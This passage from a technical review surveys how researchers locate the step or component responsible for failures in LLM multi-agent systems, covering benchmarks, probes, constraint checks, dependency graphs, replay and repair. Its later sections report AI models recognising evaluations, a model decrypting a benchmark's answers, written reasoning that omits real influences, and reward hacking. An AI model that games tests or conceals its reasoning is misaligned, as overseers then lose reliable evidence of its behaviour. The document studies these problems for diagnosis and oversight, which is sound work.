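Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would reverse the failure. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. They choose the smallest *t* for which *Z* is 1 in the actual run and 0 when the mistake at step *t* is corrected. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would give the manager the right figure, but step 2 is earlier, so the researcher is responsible.

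In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, which is the smallest *t* for which *Z* is 1 in every feasible continuation of steps 1 to *t*. After step 3 the run could still succeed, because the checker was due to compare the figure with the website. After step 4 no remaining agent had that job, so the checker is responsible.

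Both answers are useful, because the first shows where the wrong figure came from and the second shows which check let it through. But an engineer who uses only the second definition could reach the odd conclusion that adding a careless checker moves the blame away from the researcher, who behaves exactly as before. Without a checker, failure would be inevitable at step 2, and both definitions would name the researcher.

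Each definition also leaves a question unanswered. The second does not specify which continuations are feasible, so somebody has to decide. For example, the planner is unlikely to open the rival's website at step 6 and notice the error, but it could, because the model draws its words at random. Strictly speaking, then, failure is not inevitable until the report is sent. Chen and colleagues therefore count an error as recoverable only while some later agent is explicitly responsible for catching it.

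The difficulty with the first definition is what happens after the correction. Suppose the writer also gets the rival's name wrong at step 5. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps are made correct too, so repairing step 2 gives a good report. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the rest of the run unfold after the correction. Repairing step 2 alone then leaves the name wrong, and repairing step 5 alone leaves the figure wrong, so no single step passes the test. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

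Small differences in how the target step is defined can change which step is identified. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe their target both as the first "unrecoverable" failure and as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In the refund example, the first description fits step 4 and the second fits step 2. They also found a run in which Zhang and colleagues had marked a mistake that the agents later overcame. The web-browsing agent had failed, and the coordinating agent switched to one that reads files. Barke and colleagues judged that the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path. Scores from benchmarks with different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

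### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues introduced the task in 2025 with a benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and are much longer. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels before they discussed them.

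Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole run at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be the mistake. The third was a binary search, in which the model decided which half of the run contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on.

The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than guessing. On the Magentic-One runs, no method found more than 8.77% of the faulty steps. The binary search works like bisection, except that a model decides which half to keep by reading the log instead of running a test. Finding one step among 64 takes six decisions, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right 26% of the time.

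### What the agents had read

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the refund example, an investigator would see the researcher report "45 days" without knowing whether the page had failed to load or had listed 45 days. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer could not reliably find the responsible step from the outputs alone.

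The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One, a system that assembles teams of agents automatically, and a single agent that repairs software. Each trace includes the full input to every model call, the results from tools, and a description of the system. The main method in the paper that introduced the benchmark used GPT-4o, now an old model, in a harness that let it open the input and output of any step. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%.

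With the outputs alone, the same method identified the agent with 54% accuracy and the step with 17%. Full traces raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a 76% relative increase. Removing only the inputs lowered it to 19%, so the inputs mattered more than the description of the system. Comparing full traces with outputs alone is more informative than comparing the 30.3% with the 14.2% from 2025, because the runs, labels and model were the same. But the method also had the correct answer to each task, which developers often lack when a live system fails. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1%.

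Mistakes late in a run were easier to find. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% when the mistake was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last, and most of the decisive mistakes came early. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan has no visible effect until later steps fail, whereas a late mistake often contradicts something already in the trace.

### How far the experts agreed

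Researchers who build these benchmarks need to know whether people who read the same trace agree on the step where the agent went wrong, because every later score is measured against those readers' labels.

Chen and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than random labels would. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. If a run has 20 steps and labels are spread evenly over them, two people choosing at random would disagree 95% of the time. If every disagreement also counts equally, an alpha of 0.64 means that two annotators disagree on about 34% of runs (0.36 × 95%). Agreement can be measured only on runs that at least two people labelled. Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs among three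 annotators, but they do not say how many runs were labelled by more than one.

The annotators later discussed the uncertain runs until they all agreed, but three other experts might well have settled on different steps. A method can therefore be marked wrong for naming a step that one expert first chose, so nobody should expect a perfect score. Barke and colleagues report closer agreement, 0.89 on a related measure called Cohen's kappa. That figure comes from only 30 runs, and they offer it mainly as evidence that people could apply their nine categories of failure consistently.

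### Newer models on the same runs

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested models released in 2026 on Who&When with a plain prompt. They don't state the number of test runs, but all their scores are multiples of 1/63 for the shorter runs and 1/28 for the longer ones, so the test set was probably about half of the benchmark.

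| Model | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% (32 of 63) | 25.0% (7 of 28) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% (33 of 63) | 35.7% (10 of 28) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% (27 of 63) | 28.6% (8 of 28) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% (29 of 63) | 39.3% (11 of 28) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% (32 of 63) | 35.7% (10 of 28) |

On the longer runs, each correct answer adds 3.6 points to a score, and the best model got only four more right than the worst. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 24–58% for Opus 4.8 and 13–43% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These intervals overlap too much to tell which model is better. But the models in the table do much better than those of 2025, which found the faulty step in fewer than one in ten of the longer runs. Some of the gain may come from contamination, because the runs and their labels have been public since 2025.

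Naming the agent at fault was easier than finding the step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs but found the right step in only 36%. An agent such as the coordinator acts many times in a run, so a model can name the right agent and still direct an engineer to the wrong step.

### Probes for the failing step

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state contains information about the failing step that its answer leaves out. They used seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and recorded each model's internal state at the last token of every step in a run. They then trained a probe to give high scores to the steps that experts had labelled as mistakes. The probe multiplies each number in the internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. On a new run, the probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

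On the shorter runs, the probes found the failing step 37–48% of the time, depending on the model, while the best of three prompts for each model found it 11–24% of the time. On the longer runs, the probes found it 18–29% of the time and the prompts 4–18%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap and conclude that small models encode the failing step better than they state it.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled runs, while the prompted models were given none. A probe could score well by learning what mistakes in this benchmark tend to look like, whether or not the model itself would identify them as mistakes. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how accurate a method can be when it learns from labels without using a language model. It counts the words and short strings of characters in each step and learns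 which of them distinguish the labelled mistake from the other steps in its run. This method found the right step in 37.5% of the 126 shorter Who&When runs, about as often as the weakest probes. The better probes were more accurate, but they were tested on roughly half as many runs.

Zheng and colleagues trained two probes for every layer of a model and don't explain how they chose the one to report. If they chose the probe that did best on the test runs, some of its lead is luck, especially with only 28 longer runs.

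They then tried to make the models output the number of the wrong step. Using labelled runs, they picked out attention heads that had tended to focus on the mistake. For each new run, they took a vote among these heads and strengthened the signal for the winning step's number in the model's output. The models then gave the right step in 22–38% of the shorter runs, a better result than prompting achieved for any of the seven models. The method needs no label for the new run. But the intervention puts the result of the vote into the answer, so the score mainly measures how often the vote is right.

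### Inserted mistakes and natural ones

Methods that learn from labels need many labelled failures, and experts take 20 minutes or more to label each one. Researchers therefore insert mistakes into runs at known steps, which gives them as many labels as they want. Duan and colleagues found that RecordRoute located the inserted mistake in 90.86% of 6,257 such runs, but located the right step in 27.06% of 218 natural failures from TraceElephant.

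Part of this drop arises because the natural runs have about 27 steps to choose from, compared with about six in the runs with inserted mistakes, and because RecordRoute had far fewer natural failures to learn from. But two other results suggest that it partly learnt to recognise signs that a mistake had been inserted. When Duan and colleagues hid the words that carry the content, it still found 86.75% of the inserted mistakes. On agent systems it had not seen in training, it found 49.03%, slightly less than the 49.38% it would have found by always choosing the last step.

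Other trained methods have the same problem. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that its neural network found 63.29% of faulty steps in one collection of runs, nearly twice as many as a prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same network on TraceElephant, it found 18.81%. Mutation-based methods for finding bugs also looked best on faults that researchers had introduced themselves.

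### Checking each step against constraints

Engineers can find the faulty step more easily by judging each step separately, as Muthyam did with checkpoints between the layers of a question-answering system. An agent's steps seldom have a specification, so Barke and colleagues have a language model write one for each run, as a set of constraints. Some constraints cover the whole run and come from the tool descriptions and any written policy. The model derives others at each step from the task and the results so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass.

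In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated the constraint that this number must match the tool's response, recounted the options, and recorded a mismatch along with the part of the trace that proved it. A language model reads all the recorded violations and chooses the first one that is enough to explain the failure. It can disregard a violation if the rest of the run shows that the violation did no harm.

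That last stage is necessary because agents make many mistakes that don't matter. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, nearly seven per run, and only one in each run was critical. AgentRx was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating the critical step on their benchmark of 170 failed runs, with GPT-5 as the judge.

An ordinary program can check some constraints, such as whether a tool call has all its arguments. Such checks rarely catch the critical mistake, which was an invalid call in only one of the 170 runs. In 20–34% of runs, depending on the system, the agent had misread a tool's output. A program can recount T-shirts, but checking whether an agent has understood a web page usually requires another language model, which may misread the page in the same way.

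### Tracing which step used what

The order of steps in a trace doesn't show which of them mattered to the result. Liao and colleagues therefore have a language model build a graph with an arrow from each step that produced a piece of information to each step that used it. They start at the step where the failure became visible and follow the arrows backwards. In the refund example, this leads from the report to the draft and then to the researcher's figure, and leaves out the formatting. The model then goes through these steps in order and notes where an error entered, where later steps passed it on or changed it, and whether anything corrected it. They also search separately for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and the model chooses among them.

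With GPT-4o, this method found the right step in 50.0% of the shorter Who&When runs and 32.8% of the longer ones, compared with 45.6% and 29.3% for the best earlier method. The difference on the longer runs is only two runs out of 58, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Another test in the same study gives stronger evidence for the graph. When the model picked its suspects directly from the trace and everything afterwards stayed the same, accuracy fell to 29% on the shorter runs and 19% on the longer ones.

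Liao and colleagues also give the model rules for dividing responsibility, for example between an agent that writes a plan and one that carries it out. If the experts who labelled Who&When followed similar conventions, these rules would raise the score without making the method better at finding faults elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, scored only 40.5% and 24.6% with the same method. Claude Opus 5 with a plain prompt did about as well as GPT-4o with the whole method, though on a smaller sample.

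Wang and colleagues set stricter conditions for drawing an arrow from one step to another: the first must come before the second, be necessary for it, and be sufficient to cause it. This removes many accidental connections and, with other changes, improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. However, the necessity condition is a but-for test, so if two researchers had each supplied "45 days", neither would get an arrow to the draft.

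Both methods end by using a language model to infer from the trace what would have happened if a suspected step had been correct, without rerunning the agents.

### Replaying from a suspected step

Replaying a task can test whether a suspected step caused the failure. Chen and colleagues first have a model name up to three suspected steps and describe what a correct output would have been at each. They then rerun the task up to the suspected step, change that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and watch the next three steps. If these match the expected output and the original problem does not return, the result supports the suspicion.

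Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. The gain may be small partly because three steps are too few to show whether the task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues stopped at three steps because randomness in the model's output and noise from the tools increasingly obscured the effect of the correction in longer replays. They also found that many failures came from the design of the system, so correcting one step often did not make the run succeed.

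One replay to the end of the task would prove little either. Suppose that when the agents start again from a suspected step with nothing changed, they succeed 20% of the time by luck, and that correcting the step that is really responsible raises this to 60%. There are three equally likely suspects. An engineer corrects one of them and the run succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this step was responsible rises from 33% only to 60%:

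(⅓ × 0.6) / (⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.2) = 0.6

If the run fails, the probability falls to 20%, so the step is still a suspect.

The engineer needs many replays with the correction and many without it to compare. By the formula for comparing two versions of a model, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 20% one takes about 20 replays of each kind. If the correction raises the success rate only to 40%, it takes about 78 of each. Checking three suspects in the easier case takes about 80 replays, each perhaps 30 steps long. Setting the temperature to zero would remove some of the variation, but not the variation caused by server load.

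Engineers can also use the variation between repeated runs to find the step that went wrong. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method, FAMAS, which runs a failed task repeatedly and applies a form of spectrum-based localisation to the resulting traces. The method works only if some of the repeated runs succeed.

Some runs can't be repeated faithfully. The rival shop may have changed its website since the failure, and an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't start again from the same state. A harness can save every result from the first run and return it during the replay, but if a corrected agent opens a different page, the harness has no saved result for it. Huo and colleagues note that current testing tools give developers little help with controlling or replaying these conditions. A developer may therefore be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect, chance,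 the state of the outside world, or some combination.

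## Where the comparison between engineered systems and AI models fails

Suppose the shop's assistant answers "60 days" again, but this time the engineers have ruled out causes outside the model. The database holds the current policy, the search finds it, the prompt contains it, and the chips and the code that picks each word work correctly. The model still assigns "60" a higher probability than "30", even though the prompt states the limit as 30 days.

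AI models lack much of what the methods that found stale files and faulty cores require. Bisection needs an earlier version of the model that answered correctly, and even then it identifies only a release, in which every weight may have changed. Delta debugging could shrink the prompt to a few words that still produce "60", but it wouldn't show how the model gets from those words to "60". Spectrum-based scores need parts that run in some tests and not in others, but in many networks every weight takes part in every answer. Consistency-based diagnosis needs a description of how each part should behave, and nobody has one for a neuron. Training-data attribution and activation patching are designed for models, but they need the training data or the weights, which a shop that rents its model usually doesn't have.

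Most of these difficulties come from five assumptions that are safe for a circuit board and doubtful for a model.

### A standard to judge against

A part is faulty only relative to what it should do. The written policy sets a clear standard for the refund question, but most questions that customers ask a model have no such standard. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) points out that engineers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't express the desired behaviour as program logic. The missing specification is therefore the reason for using a model, not an oversight to correct later. Huo and colleagues add that the same question can have several acceptable answers, and that a product manager and a technical lead may need different ones.

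People who judge AI systems have to find a substitute. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its judging model to look for the first point where a run diverges from what an "ideal, well-exploring, cue-sensitive agent" would have done. Two judges could easily imagine different ideal agents. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that handles refunds and other requests for Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery business. No program can certify a whole conversation as correct, so reviewers judge each one against the policy in force at the time. By that rule, the answer "60 days" was correct in February but a failure after the March change.

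Developers do give a model one explicit standard, the objective that training optimises, but the model can still go wrong in two ways. The objective may reward something the developers did not want. OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" style, for example, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. Or the model may generalise in an unintended way, behaving as the objective requires in training but differently elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in game levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward for reaching the coin was correct, but training did not distinguish getting the coin from going right.

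Developers can correct a mistaken objective, but to fix unintended generalisation they need training examples in which the two rules give different results. The goblin habit seems to have involved both, since it spread to replies where the reward did not apply.

The two can't always be separated. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a small question-answering system whose reader was supposed to answer from a retrieved passage, but the reward checked only the final answer. They tested the reader by replacing passages with ones that implied the opposite answer. For example, a reader asked whether two Californian mountains are in the same state should say no if the passage places one of them in Nevada. The reader followed the passage 86% of the time before this training and 54% afterwards, barely above the 50.6% that a reader ignoring every passage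 would score. But its accuracy on the original task rose. The search sometimes returned wrong passages, so answering from memory was often safer.

A shop that trained its assistant this way while the limit was 60 days could produce the failure described above. One could call the objective mistaken because it left out the requirement to use the passage, or call it correct for the documents of the time and blame how the assistant generalised to new ones. The choice depends on how much of the developers' intention one counts as part of the objective.

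The lack of a full specification matters less if engineers can state parts of it. Cao and colleagues' test relies only on the rule that reversing the evidence should reverse the reply, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers. Huo and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, which testers call metamorphic. The shop could change the 30 to 45 in a copy of the policy and check whether the assistant's answer changes to match.

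Cao and colleagues also measure how strongly a role instruction affects each possible next token, *v*:

*u*(*v*) = log *p*(*v* | role instruction) − log *p*(*v* | neutral instruction)

Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.8 when told to answer from the passage and 0.4 when not told to. Then *u* is ln 2, or about 0.69. If further training makes the two probabilities equal, *u* falls to 0 and the instruction no longer affects that token. Cao and colleagues subtracted the average of *u* over the likely tokens and added a penalty for changes in the result. This kept the reader closer to its role but reduced accuracy somewhat. The method uses the model's behaviour before the further training as the specification, so it can't correct a model that never followed the instruction.

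### Judging parts separately

A technician can test a multiplier on its own because its correct output doesn't depend on the adder. Sculley and colleagues argued in 2015 that machine learning breaks this separation, a problem they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose one team's model relies on another team's signal, which is consistently too high. The model learns to compensate. Correcting the signal, though an improvement by itself, then makes the model worse.

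In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on a system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned these into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker chose the best. The researchers paid people to correct one part's output at a time, passed the corrected version to the next part, and asked others to rate the resulting captions for 1,000 images.

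| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Once people removed the computer, the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and generated a caption about a person instead. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more.

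These results are also evidence against complete entanglement. The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven images and could be variation in the ratings. Correcting the three parts separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, and correcting them together gained 29.1. So the effects nearly added up on average, even though some individual captions went wrong.

Similar effects appear in systems built from language models. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) divided maths problems into stages, each handled by a separate call to the same model that saw only the previous stage's output. With four stages, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems. It solved 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem, and 79.5% in a single call. Much of the loss came from instructing one stage to pass on only the quantities and the question. In a three-stage version,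 telling that stage to include the relationships between the quantities cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0.

Bu and colleagues then built a pipeline in which only one handover lost information, and gave one stage the problem again. This worked better on both benchmarks when they gave it to the stage after the loss. On one benchmark, giving it to the stage before the loss made all seven models score 0.5 to 7 points lower than no repair. An engineer might have chosen an early stage, since everything later depends on it. Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the stages' instructions which stage would suffer, but their rule failed a test whose predictions they had fixed in advance. They now locate the loss by measuring one stage at a time.

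Improvements to separate parts may also fail to add up. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the gains from three changes to a coding agent's harness, each tested separately, sum to 11.1 points, but all four changes together gained only 7.3. Several of the changes made the agent recheck its work, so together they wasted steps. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) reports that using the best-scoring model for each stage did not raise the overall success rate, perhaps because one model's output did not suit the next model.

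Other results suggest that engineers can often judge parts separately. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as tools, memory and planning. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a question-answering benchmark, tools alone did better than all five components together. But a formula that gave each component the same effect in every combination explained 92% of the variation. It also predicted results for combinations left out of the calculation better than a formula that included interactions between pairs of components. The harmful components were therefore mostly harmful whatever they were combined with, which makes them easier to find. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding components made almost no difference.

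*IF-MAP* (2026) found that giving a single agent a stronger model, without changing the rest of the workflow, helped on average. In *MonoScale* (2026), adding new agents left more than 95% of a system's earlier choices of agent unchanged. Entanglement between components is thus common but not universal, and experiments can measure it. Liu also shows that the results may not carry over from one model to another, because adding a self-checking step to tools lowered the score of the small Llama model but raised that of a larger one.

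The origin of a failure is harder to locate inside a single model. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) observes that training adjusts all of a language model's internal steps together to reduce one overall loss. No engineer has defined interfaces between these steps, so researchers choose for themselves how to divide the model into parts to test.

### One origin or three

When the stale file caused the wrong answer, the faulty part was also the part that somebody had failed to update. But if the model itself is responsible, there are three answers to where the failure began. The training cause might be thousands of web pages about 60-day refunds, or a reward that favoured answering from memory. The internal mechanism is whatever group of neurons or features raises the probability of "60". The triggering input might be the phrase "refund window", if the model answers correctly when the customer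 writes "refund period".

Removing any one of them could prevent the failure, so all three can pass the but-for test. Each needs its own method, and finding one helps little in finding the others. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward but did not identify a mechanism, while researchers who patch activations can find a mechanism without learning which training examples produced it.

Different people also have access to different parts of an AI system. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a malicious instruction hidden in the input, a model update or weak controls on transactions. The firm can examine its logs, prompts and documents, and replay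 the parts it controls, but it can't inspect the model. The model's provider can look for poisoned training data. A regulator who has only the inputs and outputs can probe the system or build an imitation of it, but will reach a less certain conclusion.

The evidence may also disappear. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that systems rarely save the model's internal states or the complete prompt, and that a provider can change a model without telling its customers. The shop might therefore test a different model from the one that gave the wrong answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an out-of-date search index and an unannounced model update as two causes of wrong output that look alike from outside.

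Hardware failures can also have three origins. Facebook's core 59 had a physical defect, probably from manufacture or wear, that affected a particular circuit and caused errors only for certain inputs. The engineers never had to find the physical cause because they could take the machine out of service. A model's owner can't similarly swap a bad group of neurons for a good one, so the cause in training matters more. If the owner doesn't fix that cause, the next model may learn the same faulty behavior.

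### Repairing what has been located

Replacing a faulty adder repairs a circuit without changing its multipliers, whereas changing a model's weights to correct a fault can affect unrelated answers. Experiments on editing facts in models have also shown that the place where tracing finds a fact is not reliably the best place to change it.

In a more recent test of repair by Jiang and colleagues, an outside model attributed each of an agent's failures to the agent's model, a written procedure, a tool or the harness. Engineers repaired the procedures, tools and harness directly. For faults in the model, the system cut the conversation off at the first wrong decision and prepared a verified correction. The researchers then compared ways of training the model on the same kind of corrections.

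Training the model to imitate the corrections made it collapse. Training it to prefer the corrected decision over the wrong one taught it to pass customers to a human immediately, and it completed only 15.1% of simulated cases. In the method that worked, the model made its own decision at the point of failure. A copy of the model, given the diagnosis and the correction, then assigned probabilities to each word, and training moved the original model's probabilities towards them. This model completed 94.1% of cases. The engineers had a verified correction in every version of the experiment, so knowing where the failure occurred and what the right decision was did not suffice to fix the model.

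Over five rounds of the successful method, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The rate for GPT-5.4, the model due to be replaced, was 4.60%. Accuracy in simulation rose from 93.0% to 94.1%, so the repairs did no obvious harm within customer service. The company reported these results itself, and a customer-service test would not reveal damage to the model's other abilities.

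Engineers can often find and fix faults without changing the weights. *TRACE* (2026) looks for faults in the material that an agent reads, such as its instructions and documents. On 60 failed conversations, it identified the responsible source in 72.7% of cases, and 82% of its repairs worked. Engineers can see which document changed and easily undo the change.

Repairs to ordinary software also have side effects. When Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround they thought was unnecessary, they exposed an older compiler fault. But Sculley and colleagues point out that compilers and similar tools can list which parts of a program depend on which others, while such tools are much less common for data. No comparable list exists for a set of weights, so engineers can look for side effects only by testing the model's behaviour.

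### Examining without changing the result

A voltmeter hardly affects the circuit it measures, but a model receives a test as text, which may contain signs that it is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. For a randomly chosen pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. In 2026, Anthropic described runs in which Claude Opus 4.6, working on a web-search benchmark, inferred that its question came from a test, identified the test and decrypted the answers.

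A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed internal features related to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This result is better evidence than the remarks alone that the suspicion affects behaviour, although suppressing features can also disturb a model in other ways.

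Engineers may also rely on the reasoning a model writes before answering, which can omit what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, inserted hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. If the shop's model writes that it consulted the policy and then answers "60", its statement is weak evidence that the policy affected the answer. Cao and colleagues' 2026 result supports this, since their reader gave more correct answers while relying less on the passages it was supposed to use.

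Engineers can reduce the problem by not relying on staged tests or on the model's own account. Jiang and colleagues inspect real conversations, and in simulations they check business records, rather than the agent's statements, to see whether a refund was made. Swapping the document directly tests the policy's effect. A model's ability to recognise tests is also unlikely to explain a simple factual error such as "60 days", because training gives the model no reason to answer that question differently in a test. It is a bigger concern for behaviour that training has penalised, such as deceiving a user, because a model could learn to avoid that behaviour only in situations that resemble a test.

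### A difference of degree

Many large engineered systems would fail the same five conditions. When Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, its software worked as designed, so the fault was in what the designers had left out. Facebook's cache servers and network switches influenced each other through delays of two milliseconds. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Examining an ordinary system can change it too, since detailed checks made errors rarer on some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

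The objection largely holds for entanglement between components. Software had this problem long before language models, and Liu's results suggest that it is sometimes mild. The objection also holds for the side effects of repairs to a prompt, a document or a tool. Changes to weights are still harder to check, but only in that they need more testing.

Nobody writes a complete specification for a large program, but a programmer wrote each line for some purpose, and an engineer can check whether the line serves it. No one chose the value of a particular weight in an AI model for a purpose, so an engineer can't check a weight in the same way. The difference is smaller for outputs, because people can judge a model's outputs against a written policy as well as they can judge a program's.

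The three origins still distinguish AI models from hardware, but less sharply. Hardware failures can have the same origins, but owners can usually replace the failed part without looking further for the cause. AI models are also harder to examine. Investigators could find the Volkswagen code that detected tests because engineers had written it as a separate function. A model can acquire a similar response from training without anyone intending it, and there may be no separate part to find.

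The older methods therefore still apply to much of an AI system, depending on which layer engineers are searching. Chen and colleagues list three conditions that these methods usually require: distinct states, traceable runs, and parts that behave nearly the same way each time. Serving code mostly meets these conditions, and agents meet the first two if the harness keeps complete records. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes agent methods that adapt spectrum-based ranking and deliberate intervention from software debugging.

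Such methods need adjusting for chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a suspected step in several ways, reruns everything after it, and holds the step responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. If a rerun succeeds by luck 20% of the time, five replacements would give a step that had nothing to do with the failure a 67% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) of being held responsible.

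In the table, "training" covers the machines, data and rewards that produce a model, and "weights" covers the finished network.

| Method | Serving code and harness | Training | Weights | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Works if engineers repeat unreliable tests | Shows which saved version first had the habit, but not why | Compares versions only, since one set of weights has no history | Works for changes to prompts and tools |
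| Shrinking the input | Works | Usually needs too many training runs | Finds the trigger but not the mechanism | Works if the harness can reproduce tool results |
| Spectrum-based scores | Work if the fault affects which lines run | Need many training runs | Fail where every weight runs every time | Need some repeated runs to succeed |
| Consistency-based diagnosis | Works where interfaces have specifications | Works for machines that should give identical results, but not for data | Fails, because nobody can describe correct parts | Works in part, with constraints written for each run |
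| Logs and traces | Work if they record the server and the full prompt | Work for machines; data need records of their origin | Can record internal states, but not what they mean | Work if they include each agent's inputs |
| Training-data attribution | Does not apply | Works in part, and poorly when many examples teach the same thing | Does not identify the mechanism | Could explain one model's habit, but not a failure between agents |
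| Activation patching | Does not apply | Does not identify the training cause | Tests whether a part affects the answer, but several groups may pass | Tests one model call at a time |
| Replay with one change | Works if engineers can restore the conditions | Works with repeatable training, at high cost | Works for changed prompts and patched states | Needs many runs and a stable outside world |
| CAST | Works | Works for decisions about data, rewards and release | Does not look inside the network | Works if each agent has a defined responsibility |
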